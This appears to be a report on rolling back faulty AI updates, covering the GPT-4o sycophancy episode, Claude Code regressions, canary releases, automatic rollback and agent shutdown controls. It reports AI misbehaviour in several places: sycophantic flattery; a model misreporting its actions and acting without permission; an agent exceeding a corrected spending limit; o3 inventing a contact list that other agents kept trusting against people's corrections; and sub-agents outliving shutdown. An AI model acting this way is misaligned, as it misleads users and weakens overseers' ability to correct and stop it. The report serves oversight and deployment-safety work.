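The fallback worked. The new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so a faster one would have saved at most a day. Recognising the problem took longer, about three days from the start of the release. A release test for sycophancy could have prevented the episode.

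OpenAI also had to withdraw the whole update, because once training has combined several changes in one network, operators cannot remove the effect of the thumbs-up signal and keep the benefits of newer data. The earlier version had not passed a release test for sycophancy either, so OpenAI chose it as the baseline based on experience rather than a test score.

### Whether the new release process helped

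After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural faults such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Previously, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also planned to give expert testers' judgements more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

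Some evidence suggests that behavioural faults now block releases. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

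This is a real change from 2025, but it involves different faults and a major new model, so it provides little evidence about whether the process would catch a subtle change of tone in a routine update.

Public evidence on sycophancy itself is thin. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported in September 2026 that some users found ChatGPT as flattering as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Even if ChatGPT had passed all five, it could still flatter users in up to 45% of similar cases.

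### Three withdrawn changes in Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, none of which involved retraining a model.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
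| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users objected. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default, so Anthropic restored the old one.

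The second contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it did so on every later turn as well. The agent therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

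The third limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. A decline that small can take thousands of tasks to detect.

As with GPT-4o, users reported problems that the tests had missed. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But Anthropic could reverse each change separately, because the changes were to settings, code and prompt text rather than parts of one trained network.

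The changes overlapped, which slowed the diagnosis. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Releasing one change at a time would make such faults easier to trace, but it would also slow development.

### Release to a small group first

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first and waiting before expanding. Anthropic now promises such waiting times, called soak periods, and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. In April 2025, releasing a ChatGPT update to 1% of users would still have reached about five million people a week, but the other 99% would have avoided the fault if OpenAI had recognised it before expanding the release.

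A fault that affects few requests can still go unnoticed in a small release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case from 2025, when the company was already using small "canary" groups. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

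On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Operators who watch only the average can miss harm concentrated in this way.

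### Automatic return and its false alarms

An automatic rollback compares the new version with the old one and restores the old one when some measure falls too far. It can act in minutes, but each check may raise a false alarm. If a system checks every hour and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has an 82% chance of triggering at least one within a week.

Keeping that weekly risk at 5% limits the risk per check to about 0.03%, so the system needs stronger evidence and reacts more slowly to small declines. Automatic return therefore suits large, easily measured failures, such as crashes or a jump in tool errors. For subtler faults, people should be able to withdraw an update without waiting for a statistical result.

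In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back a change on both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. It had confirmed that a fault in how its software selected tokens affected Haiku 3.5, but could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. When the old version is available and works well, withdrawing a change that was not at fault does little harm.

### Switching off one capability

When one tool or agent is faulty, operators can disable it and leave the rest running. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* recommends this to Amazon's cloud customers. It advises placing the switch at the gateway, the point through which an agent's tool calls pass, so that operators can block a tool without releasing a new version of the agent.

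Each switch needs a planned substitute for whatever it turns off. If an advanced search tool fails, the agent can use keyword search, and if live data are unavailable, it can use stored values. AWS advises operators to test whether these substitutes give acceptable results, not just whether they run without errors. It also recommends telling users when a feature is off and setting alarms for when agents use substitutes more often than normal, which can reveal a failing tool before anyone has switched it off.

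This is stated practice rather than evidence that the switches work, and AWS gives no failure rates. A block at the gateway stops only calls to the tool. The tool's description can still distort the agent's answers, so operators should also remove it from the prompt.

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues suggest giving the people who oversee agents the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual control. Without that authority, a reviewer may notice a fault but be unable to act.

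Reid and colleagues also point out that agents launched by a coordinating agent can keep running after it shuts down. They therefore recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down every agent below it, and that each agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. Operators can test human reviewers by inserting known errors into the stream of decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. The report is non-binding guidance.

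### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only what a system does next. OpenAI acknowledged that the faulty GPT-4o had encouraged anger and impulsive actions, and restoring the old model could not undo anything a user had done on the faulty one's advice.

The problem is greater for agents that act on their own. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above that. Enforcing the new limit or restoring an older version of the agent can't cancel the contract, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

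They recommend checking authority again before each important action and allowing a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final. These measures keep an action reversible for longer, much as a Simplex monitor switches while recovery is still possible. But the cooling-off period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. A 24-hour delay would have been too short to catch the faults in the GPT-4o update or in any of the three changes to Claude Code.

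A fault can also persist in data after a rollback. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several AI agents shared files while organising an event. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not. Replacing o3 would have left the file and the other agents' memories in place.

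Operators can prepare for a rollback by saving checkpoints of the agents' state during long tasks. They also need a record of which version wrote each file or memory, so that they can remove the faulty entries without deleting everything else. Conversations have the same problem, because a restored model that continues an old chat still has the withdrawn version's flattering answers in its context.

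Other parts of a system may also come to depend on the new version, as TeamTR's agents do when they train alongside a new teammate. Anthropic found a hidden dependency of this kind in August 2025, when engineers removed a workaround for a problem they believed they had fixed. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, which began to affect users. Restoring an old version can also expose such a dependency if another component has changed since that version last ran.

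When the dependent systems belong to several organisations, no single operator can restore them all. Software registries can withdraw a faulty release and stock exchanges can halt trading, but Reid and colleagues find no agreed way to coordinate such steps across the platforms that agents use. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have after stopping a system that other companies rely on.
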